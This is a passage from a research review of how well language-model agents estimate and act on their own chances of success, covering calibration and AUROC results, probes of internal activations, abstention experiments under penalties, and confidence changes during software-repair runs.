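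Because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, a higher success rate does not automatically raise it. The rising AUROC of the Claude models is therefore better evidence of improving self-assessment than their falling overconfidence. But AUROC also depends on the choice of tasks, since ranking is easier when a set mixes trivial tasks with nearly impossible ones than when all the tasks look alike. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a score pooled over many tasks reflects these differences in difficulty as well as foresight. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89, based on about 70 judgements, for agents' initial beliefs about whether Terminal-Bench tasks were feasible. This is far above the values on SWE-bench Pro, and a wide spread of difficulty may be one reason.

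Results on ordinary questions suggest that calibration can improve or worsen independently of ability. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.0% of questions correctly and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, answered 74.5%. That difference is too small to affect calibration much, yet the expected calibration error fell by about half, from 0.141 to 0.069. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, accuracy rose by seven points, but the calibration error worsened slightly, from 0.124 to 0.141. Something other than general capability seems to drive these changes, perhaps the details of how developers train each model. That would also explain why Barkan and colleagues' results show a trend in one model family but not in two others.

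The studies also differed in their prompts and in the information available to the models. Barkan and colleagues warned the models about costly mistakes, Suvarna and colleagues gave no warning, and Kaddour and colleagues let the estimating agent investigate first. None of the studies varied these conditions while holding the model and tasks fixed, so the separate effect of each is unknown. But access to the code did not prevent very large errors.

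A limited search found no measurements of how confident the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are before they start agent tasks. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of self-assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks released with it in July 2026, mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In *AgentTime* (2026), where models scored their own finished programs, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work, while Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than ten points. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), where models reviewed solutions, Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong ones, while GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of the correct ones. Because newer models can be too harsh as well as too generous, the overconfidence of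 older models is a poor guide to how a new one will err.

### How people compare

Barkan and colleagues note that human results on long coding tasks would be very expensive to collect. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes how psychologists there compared people with chatbots on shorter tasks. Both groups answered trivia questions, predicted the results of American football games and Academy Awards, and identified drawings. Their success rates were similar, and both tended to overestimate how well they would do. Afterwards, people adjusted their estimates, but the chatbots did not. For example, people who had expected to get 18 answers right and got 15 would typically put their score at about 16.

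Predicting which answers will be right is hard for people as well. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) measured how well confidence matched correctness on football predictions, using a coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. People and chatbots all scored between 0.05 and 0.24, with no difference between the groups. Barkan and colleagues, summarising the later published version of this study, note that the models' discrimination was comparable to or better than people's, and that the models' AUROC values were similar to those on BigCodeBench.

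So people are also weak at predicting their own successes, at least on trivia and football. These studies did not test how well experienced programmers predict which repairs they can finish in a codebase they know, which would be a more informative comparison. *ConfidenceBench* included one human tester, who almost matched the best model's Brier score (0.105 against 0.103) and had a slightly lower calibration error, but one person is too few to show what people in general can do.

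People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o changed less with difficulty than people's does. If confidence falls more slowly than success as tasks get harder, overconfidence grows. An agent whose estimates seem reasonable on routine work would then accept too many tasks when given harder ones.

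The same three models also changed their stated confidence when told to answer as an expert or as a layperson, although their accuracy stayed the same. Their stated confidence therefore isn't a simple measure of their ability.

### What the estimates are based on

An agent could estimate its chances from how hard the task looks, which any competent observer might judge, or from something specific to itself, such as whether it remembers how a particular program works. The difference matters to whoever delegates the task because another model can judge how hard it looks, but only the agent can supply knowledge specific to itself. Researchers have tried to separate the two by checking whether a model predicts its own results better than another model predicts them.

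*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this directly by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam-style questions each of them had answered correctly. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did, so any special insight Llama may have had into its own answers helped less than Qwen's greater skill at judging answers.

Such a test could miss knowledge that a model has but does not express. To look for it, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these at the last word of a question, before the model had written any of its answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, μ_true, and for those it got wrong, μ_false. The difference between the averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, points from failure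 towards success. A new question with activations h then receives the score

(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. This simple kind of classifier is called a linear probe. The researchers trained one on trivia for each of six open models and compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a predictor that saw only the text of the question. The AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six, were:

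| Test questions | Question text only | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Olympic medal winners | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

On factual questions, the model's activations held considerably more information about its chances than its stated percentage did, so asking for a number is an imperfect way to find out what a model could in principle report. About 160 example questions were enough to find a usable direction in the activations. But for the other five models, the text-only predictor beat the probe on trivia, which both had been trained on, so much of the available information about a model's chances is in the wording of the question. No method did well for any model on word problems that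 need several steps of reasoning, which are more like an agent's work than naming the country a city is in.

A probe that beats a text-only predictor may still be detecting general difficulty, which any language model could represent internally. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting each model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models. Across three models of similar size, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal that predicted one model's success usually predicted another's too. When the researchers looked only at questions where the models' results differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones.

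Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage on factual questions reflects memory. Each model retains its own set of obscure facts, and traces of a successful recall may be present before it answers. This fits the small self-specific gap that Kadavath and colleagues found on trivia in 2022. The success of a chain of reasoning, by contrast, may depend on mistakes that the model has not yet made when it reads the question.

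*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) supports that explanation. Probes predicted how difficult people find a problem more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64 (1 means that two orderings match exactly). The more reasoning the model GPT-OSS was set to do, the less accurately a probe taken beforehand predicted its success. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) also found that activations matched human ratings of difficulty more closely than they matched ratings derived from language models' results. A model may therefore represent what people find hard accurately and still predict its own failures poorly.

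For many purposes, how hard other models find a task is a good enough guide to how hard a given model will find it. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested how well models that interpret images predicted their own accuracy at different kinds of task. The average accuracy of other models was enough to correctly predict which of two kinds a model would do better on 94% to 98% of the time. Before being trained on their own results, models overestimated their accuracy by an average of 13 to 16 points. Afterwards, their average prediction was within 2 points of the truth. The training corrected their overconfidence but added little self-specific discrimination, because it taught them no more about which kinds were hard for them in particular than another model's results would have.

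Models also predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool, then compared their answers with what they actually did. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. When the models were asked instead about capable AI agents in general, with the same items in view, it was 0.28. More advanced models showed no detectable gain in knowledge specific to themselves.

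Models do seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict what it would do in other cases. The model's own explanation helped more than one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from access to the model's hidden reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which have none. The models gave these explanations after answering, so the result doesn't show how much of this information is available before a task begins.

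None of the three studies of practical work ran the decisive comparison, in which one model predicts another's chances before the work starts. The predictions they collected seem to reflect a shared impression of the tasks more than each model's knowledge of itself. In 87% of cases, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed before the repairs began on whether the agent would succeed, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. When the models agreed, they were right only 13% of the time. Models that usually give high estimates will usually agree by this measure, so the 87% is weak evidence by itself that they judged the tasks alike. Still, asking a second model would seldom have warned anyone that a repair was going to fail.

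## Whether agents act on their stated confidence

The evidence is mixed on whether language models use their estimates of success when deciding what to do. Barkan and colleagues concluded that models' choices of contracts were roughly rational given their stated confidence, but Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering questions no matter how large the penalty for a mistake.

### Nine contracts in a row

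The models made their own decisions in the second experiment of the December 2025 paper by Barkan and colleagues, the one with nine dollar contracts. Nine tasks, each either solvable or not, can come in 2⁹ = 512 orders, and every model worked through one sequence for each order. Exactly half of the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, and earlier results gave no clue about the next task. They could only show a model how often it was failing. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had chosen the tasks, so for these two they replaced any task that didn't fit.)

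The model gave its estimate and its decision in one line. If it accepted, it wrote the function and then saw whether the code had passed and how much money it had made so far. All of this stayed in its context when the next offer came. If it declined, it didn't see whether it would have succeeded, so a model that became cautious also got less feedback.

Eight contracts are enough to show that a model's estimates are badly inflated. A model that accepts all eight will fail four on average. If it estimated a 90% chance of success on each contract and those estimates were correct, it would fail four or more in only about one in 200 sequences.

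On the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's estimates and the share of contracts it accepted hardly changed, so its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates fell only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more at the end than at the start. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

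The successful models made their extra profit mainly by declining contracts more often. They did not become much better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. AUROC rose somewhat for most models, stayed flat for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell for several smaller models. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing here, but by becoming stricter it can move to a more profitable point on the same ROC curve. In effect, these models recalibrated themselves, while in the July 2025 study the researchers had done this for them.

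In the instructions, the researchers warned the models that some contracts were very challenging and asked them to decline any they weren't confident about. They also explained that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more judicious. The results therefore show that some models can apply a lesson about their failures once someone has explained it to them, though GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour even with the warning. A comparison run without the warning would be needed to test whether models can draw the lesson on their own.

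### Whether the decisions were rational

To test whether the models acted on their estimates, Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence threshold t that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. They fitted a separate threshold for each value of w, the model's profit or loss when the offer came (from −8 to 8 dollars), because a rational agent may become more or less cautious as its wealth changes. The thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

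They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. When its estimate is exactly at the threshold, an agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

t·u(w + 1) + (1 − t)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u is the utility of wealth. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the utility of every other level in turn. For every model, utility rose with wealth, as it should for an agent that prefers more money to less. Barkan and colleagues took the two results together as evidence that the models decided rationally and chose badly only because their estimates were too high.

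The second result is not evidence of rationality, because the method guarantees it. The equation can be rearranged as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − t) / t] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The factor (1 − t)/t is positive for any threshold t between 0 and 1. The step from u(0) to u(1) is positive by definition, so every other step must be positive too. Even a model that chose its threshold at random at each level of wealth would therefore appear to have a rising utility function.

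The accuracy of the fitted thresholds is better evidence, but it has to be compared with a baseline. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold of zero predicts 95% of its decisions correctly, whatever its estimates were. The test is most informative for models that declined often, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also scored each threshold on the decisions they had used to choose it, which makes the fit look better than it would on new decisions.

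The reply format probably also made estimates and decisions agree more closely. The model wrote its percentage first and its decision directly after it. Language models generate each word based on the words before it, so a model that has just written "95%" is likely to follow it with "YES". If nobody had asked for an estimate, the model might not have used one to decide.

Barkan and colleagues used the same thresholds to find that every model was risk-averse. They measured risk aversion with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′, a standard measure in economics of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as wealth grows. Approximating the derivatives from the steps on either side of w gives a coefficient of 2(2t − 1), where t is the threshold. The coefficient is therefore the threshold on a different scale, and is positive whenever the threshold is above 50%. Whether a positive value shows an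 aversion to risk depends on why the threshold is high.

Taken literally, a high confidence threshold implies implausibly strong risk aversion. If a model required 80% confidence to take an even $1 bet, whatever its wealth, each extra dollar would be worth a quarter as much to it as the one before. The model should then refuse a bet with a 70% chance of winning $8 and a 30% chance of losing $1, even though that bet gains $5.30 on average.

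A more plausible explanation is that the models discounted their own estimates. If the tasks a model rates at 80% succeed only half the time, even an agent that doesn't mind risk should accept a dollar contract only when its estimate is at least 80%. The models had seen much of their work fail and had read that failure was a sign of overconfidence, so they had reason to discount their estimates. They may instead have been following the instruction to decline contracts they weren't confident about.

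Bets with known odds would help separate these explanations. A risk-averse model should often refuse a bet with a 60% chance of winning a dollar and a 40% chance of losing one, while a model that discounts only its own estimates should accept it.

Most models also seemed less risk-averse once they had lost more than two dollars. Barkan and colleagues compare this with prospect theory, a psychological account in which people take more risks when they are behind. But a model could lose that much only by accepting contracts and failing, so this group over-represents sequences in which the model kept accepting. This selection may partly explain the apparent drop in risk aversion.

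Every contract paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have required more confidence before accepting a contract if failure had cost nine dollars.

### When the stakes change

Wang and colleagues varied the stakes, but with exam questions instead of contracts. In their RiskEval test, the penalty for a wrong answer was λ times the reward for a correct one, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). They gave ten models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions from many fields).

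The models' stated confidence stayed about the same as λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, rose from 0.1 to 100. This is correct, since the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right. But their decisions about whether to answer should have changed, and they hardly did. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions matched what the rule prescribed for their stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time.

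Applying the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence raised their scores on HLE but left them below zero. The table compares HLE with the two easier collections for four of the ten models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. In each cell, the first number is the score from the model's own decisions and the second is the score when a program applies the threshold.

| Model | HLE | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K |
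|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 → −0.004 | −0.274 → 0.000 | 0.005 → 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 → −0.462 | −0.149 → −0.058 | 0.008 → 0.019 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 → −0.169 | −0.063 → 0.007 | 0.019 → 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 → −0.033 | −0.107 → 0.002 | 0.015 → 0.022 |

(The researchers divided every score by 1 + λ. At a penalty of 10, a correct answer therefore counts 0.09 and a wrong one −0.91, so even a perfect model would score only slightly above zero.)

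The program helped mainly by stopping the models from answering. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on HLE averaged 51%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10. The program therefore withheld most of its answers, which brought its score close to zero, the score for never answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 85% on the same questions, and it still lost heavily because many of its wrong answers passed the threshold. On GSM8K the models were usually right, so the program had few wrong answers to withhold. It slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score there because the model was underconfident and the program withheld correct answers.

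Telling the models to abstain when their confidence was too low made almost no difference. But both versions of the instructions also told them to give their best answer, which may have encouraged them to answer everything.

Prompt wording can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Each question came with an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct was below a given threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

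Wording alone might explain why the models in RiskEval abstained so rarely, but not why they abstained about equally often at every penalty, since only the penalty changed in the wording.

Other models do respond to stakes. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions under four scoring rules, ranging from 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one to 8 points and −1. If refusing earns nothing, the confidence above which a model should answer ranges from 89% down to 11%. Under the two most generous rules, a model should never refuse, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. According to Moon's summary, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but still departed from the choices that would have maximised their score. They chose better when the researchers split the problem into answering, estimating confidence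 and calculating the expected score.

### Whether confidence drives the decision

A model could ignore penalties and still base its decisions on its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. As a measure of its confidence, they recorded the probability it assigned to the option it chose, corrected using its results on other questions. Then they asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

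The earlier probability predicted which questions GPT-4o would skip. Its effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen gave similar results. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time, so the finding applies to models that abstain fairly readily.

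GPT-4o used its confidence, but not very effectively. When it had to answer everything, it was right on 63.7% of questions and wrong on 36.3%. When it could abstain, it was right on 30.0%, wrong on 13.4% and skipped the rest. For every 100 questions, it gave up about 34 correct answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 1.5 times the reward for a correct one. The researchers hadn't specified any rewards or penalties, and had only advised the model that it was better to be safe than sorry.

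Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects Gemma 3 27B's decision to abstain by altering the model's activations. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, did the same for 25 on which the preference was weak, and calculated the difference. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions, a technique called activation steering. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, they attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence between the answers and the abstain option, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

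This split is less informative than it looks. The researchers measured the shift as a change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The model always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained whenever abstaining had the higher probability. A change in the gap is therefore almost the same as a change in the decision. The steering clearly controlled whether the model answered, but it may have directly changed the model's inclination to answer rather than its belief about being right.

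In a further experiment, the researchers told the models what threshold to use. The model had to judge its confidence silently, answer if it was above T% and otherwise abstain, with T ranging from 0 to 100. The models abstained more as T rose. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T = confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when T was only 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions when T was 10%, although blind guessing would have been right more often than that.

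The multiplier on confidence was 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at T = 100. These models could therefore apply a given threshold, but only roughly, and Gemma did so only with the reworded instruction.

### What stated confidence predicts

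These analyses measured confidence mainly by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Users usually see only stated confidence, and many providers don't reveal the probabilities. When Kumaran and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in words, the ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet adding the ratings to the probabilities improved predictions of when a model would abstain.

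A follow-up paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026), examined what these ratings measure. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, without telling them that they could later withdraw their answers. Kumaran then showed each model its answer again and had it either commit to the answer, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or reply "I don't know". Kumaran calculated two AUROC values for the same ratings, one for how well they predicted whether the answer was correct and one for how well they predicted whether the model would commit to it.

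The ratings predicted commitment better. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for commitment was 0.16 higher on average. The same was true of the four reasoning models in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Answer probabilities predicted both outcomes about equally well.

A gap like this can arise even if the ratings estimate only correctness. Suppose a model commits whenever its stated confidence is above 70%. The ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but their AUROC for correctness might be 0.65 because they are inaccurate.

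Kumaran tested whether the ratings contained information beyond the answer probabilities by removing the part that those probabilities could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was correct (0.49). In some cases, answers with a lower remainder were more likely to be right, even though the model was more likely to withdraw them.

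The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar separation. A linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later commit, using activations from immediately after it had answered and before it was told it would have to make a decision. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations.

Kumaran then steered the model along a direction derived from its confidence ratings, after removing the part that direction shared with answer probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. This is better evidence than the earlier steering experiment that confidence influences whether the model abstains, because the ratings came from a stage where it could not abstain.

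The results are consistent with stated confidence being a belief about being right. A model that gets a date wrong may rate its answer highly and later stand by it because of the same error. Its confidence would then predict its decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, even though the rating was an estimate of correctness. Removing the part of stated confidence shared with answer probability makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model can misjudge a finished answer in ways that answer probability doesn't reflect. Kumaran accepts that the ratings contain some information about correctness, and that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence.

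The finding weakens one inference from the contracts. Barkan and colleagues argued that the models were probably reporting their confidence reliably, because their decisions matched their estimates so closely. But the two would also match if the percentage mostly reflected how willing the model was to accept a contract. When an agent puts its chances at 95%, we can therefore be more certain that it will take the job than that it will finish it.

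### Using confidence without working out the threshold

One way to reconcile these results is that models do consult their confidence when they decide, but can't work out from the stakes how much confidence they need. To choose well, an agent must estimate its chance of success, derive a threshold from the payoffs and compare the two. The experiments left different parts of this to the model:

| Experiment | Task | Chance of success | Threshold | Did the model follow it? |
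|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar contracts | Writing one function | Model estimates it | Follows from the payoffs, always 50% | Usually required more than 50% |
| RiskEval | Exam questions | Model estimates it | Follows from the penalty | Hardly at all |
| Instructed thresholds | Multiple-choice questions | Model estimates it | Given | Roughly |
| Small models with stated odds | Short factual questions | Given | Given | Hardly at all |

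The middle two rows fit this explanation well. Models adjusted their behaviour when they were given the threshold as a number, but not when they had to derive it from a penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* also fits, because models improved when researchers split the decision into steps, which suggests that they can do the parts better than they can combine them.

The last row doesn't fit. Moon showed the small models one of their own answers, told them how likely it was to be correct and gave them the threshold. The models only had to compare the two numbers. For example, if the answer is 80% likely to be correct, a model should give it when the threshold is 50% and abstain when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

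These models also contradicted themselves when they had to judge their own answers. Without the line that named "I abstain" as a reply, some models declined questions at a low threshold but answered the same questions at a higher one. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

Larger models seem better at comparing their confidence with a threshold, but they still aren't good at it. Moon describes a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. An overconfident model could get that result even if it made the comparison perfectly.

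The explanation is therefore plausible for large models but unproven. No model was tested in both RiskEval and the study that gave explicit thresholds, though the two studies shared some model families. The questions also differed, and models replied with a single digit in one study and with an answer in their own words plus a confidence level in the other. A direct test would give one model the same questions under two sets of instructions, one stating only the penalty and the other only the threshold that follows from it. If the model abstained correctly only when given the threshold, the failure would lie in deriving it from the penalty.

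If that is where models fail, the remedy is simple in principle, because a program can calculate c/(r + c) without error, though it would still depend on the model's estimates. Moon tried this with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on results from the same questions used for the test, a program applying a 50% threshold clearly beat the models' own decisions. But the program did worse than the models on their own with the "I abstain" line when Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another.

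None of these experiments tested an agent on a long task. All of them used question answering except the contract experiment, in which the models wrote single functions. The instructions also usually gave the payoffs or thresholds. An agent repairing a payroll system would have to infer from its surroundings how much harm a failed change might do. That is harder than reading a value of λ, which the models in RiskEval already ignored. In the contract experiment, the model also had to state its chances of success immediately before every decision, whereas an agent at work usually acts without being asked for an estimate.

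## Continuing, stopping and asking for more during a task

An agent that has accepted a task can usually still stop, so it faces a new decision at every step. Let V be the value of success, C the cost of the remaining work, and p the chance that this work will lead to success. Continuing brings pV − C on average and stopping brings nothing, so the agent should continue when

pV > C

Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision to continue, because stopping would not bring it back. Continuing is in effect a new contract, in which the agent gains V − C if it succeeds and loses C if it fails. Substituting these values for r and c in c/(r + c) gives a decision threshold of C/V.

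Suppose success is worth $100 and finishing will cost another $30, so the threshold for continuing is a 30% chance of success. An agent that estimates its chance at 70% expects to gain 0.7 × $100 − $30 = $40, so it continues. If its true chance is 20%, continuing loses $10 on average.

The rule doesn't stop the agent from repeating this mistake. If the $30 runs out and the agent believes another $30 would give it a 70% chance of success, it again expects to gain $40. If each round actually succeeds 20% of the time, the agent spends an average of $150 over five rounds to earn $100. The money lost in earlier rounds is no reason to stop, but the failures are evidence about p. If the 70% estimates were right, three failures in a row would happen less than 3% of the time, so an agent that has failed three times should lower its next estimate.

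An agent that will learn something along the way can sensibly continue when its chance of success is below C/V. Suppose the first $5 of the $30 pays for a test that shows whether the current approach will work. If the true chance is 0.2, then one time in five the test shows that it will, and the agent spends the other $25 to earn $100. If the agent stops when the test shows the approach will fail, it gains an average of 0.2 × 75 − 5 = $10, whereas committing the whole $30 would lose an average of $10. To benefit in this way, the agent needs estimates that rise during runs that will succeed and fall during runs that will fail.

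### When the working agent gives the estimate

Barkan and colleagues expected agents to estimate their chances more accurately as they became familiar with a task, and tested this in the third experiment of their December 2025 paper. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models (counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two) worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs reported in real software. Each agent had 70 tool calls per task, which was usually more than it needed. After every call, it estimated its chance of fixing the bug with the calls it had left, and after submitting its work, it gave a final estimate. The researchers told each agent that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, not its success, and that some tasks might be impossible for it.

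For most models, the estimates did not improve as expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse, although the researchers had thought that reasoning training might teach a model to notice its mistakes.

The Sonnet models' ability to tell future successes from future failures rose early in the run and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which widened the gap between the two groups. Confidence on tasks they would fail rose more slowly but kept rising, which narrowed the gap again. To illustrate with invented numbers, average confidence might start at 70% on successes and 65% on failures, move to 90% and 70%, and end at 92% and 90%. Someone deciding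 which runs to stop would find such an agent's confidence most useful fairly early in the run and of little use near the end.

By contrast, the OpenAI models, except GPT-5.1 with reasoning, became steadily better at telling successes from failures as they worked. Several Sonnet models also recovered much of this ability after submitting, when asked to reflect on their finished work. But only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) had a significantly higher AUROC at the very end than after their first tool call.

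The experiment tested only the estimate of p. The agents faced no penalty for tool calls within the limit, and none had to decide whether to give up.

### When a separate agent gives the estimate

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work. Their separate estimating agent, which read the record of the work so far, gave these results at its three checkpoints:

| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
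|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

As average confidence fell, the estimates moved closer to the true success rates, at least at first. Claude's fell too far, going from 31 points overconfident at the first checkpoint to 10 points underconfident at the last. But the reviewing agents did not become much better at identifying the runs that would fail. Their average confidence for successful runs and for failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout.

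Claude's confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points on average) than in runs that failed (38 points), though the correlation with the outcome was weak. An operator who stopped every run that Claude rated below 30% at the three-quarter point would probably have stopped most runs, and would have been about as likely to stop a run that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

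Gemini's estimates became somewhat more informative after the first checkpoint, though the improvement is uncertain because only 22 Gemini runs succeeded. The estimates were still 45 points too high at the last checkpoint, so an operator would have had to correct them before using them to decide when to stop a run.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Neither study compared the two kinds of estimator on the same runs, so any explanation of the difference is an interpretation. The difference may come from who gave the estimate. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the agent judging the work had chosen each step itself and had its own plans in its context. These could make the agent less likely to conclude that its approach has failed, just as a stated percentage can sway the decision written after it. Kaddour and colleagues presented the work to a reviewer as another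 agent's, and their prompt suggested asking whether the approach was sound and looking for signs of confusion, which encourages the reviewer to doubt any unfinished repair.

The averages also cover different stages of the work. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, every run was still unfinished at the three-quarter point. Barkan and colleagues plotted confidence against the number of tool calls and, when an agent submitted early, carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps. Their later averages therefore include many agents that had finished and thought they had fixed the fault.

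Confidence seems to rise sharply once the work is finished. Claude's average estimate rose from 17% at the three-quarter point to 61% when Kaddour and colleagues showed it the completed patches, and GPT-5.2-Codex's rose from 47% to 73%. If estimates are generally low for unfinished work and high for finished work, the two studies could disagree even with the same estimator. The studies also used different tasks and models, and SWE-bench Pro requires larger changes than SWE-bench Verified.

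Evidence from research tasks suggests that working on a task doesn't always make agents overconfident. In *Last Step Matters*, five open models searched the web for answers to hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Their final confidence was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run when they succeeded, and 6 points below it when they failed. Confidence at the end of a run separated successes from failures better here than it did in software repair, possibly because an agent looking for a fact can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, while an agent repairing software may have no test that covers the fault.

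Stated confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones too late to save much work. Its average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at 90%, and 0.85 at the end. Combining it with measures based on word probabilities did not improve the early predictions.

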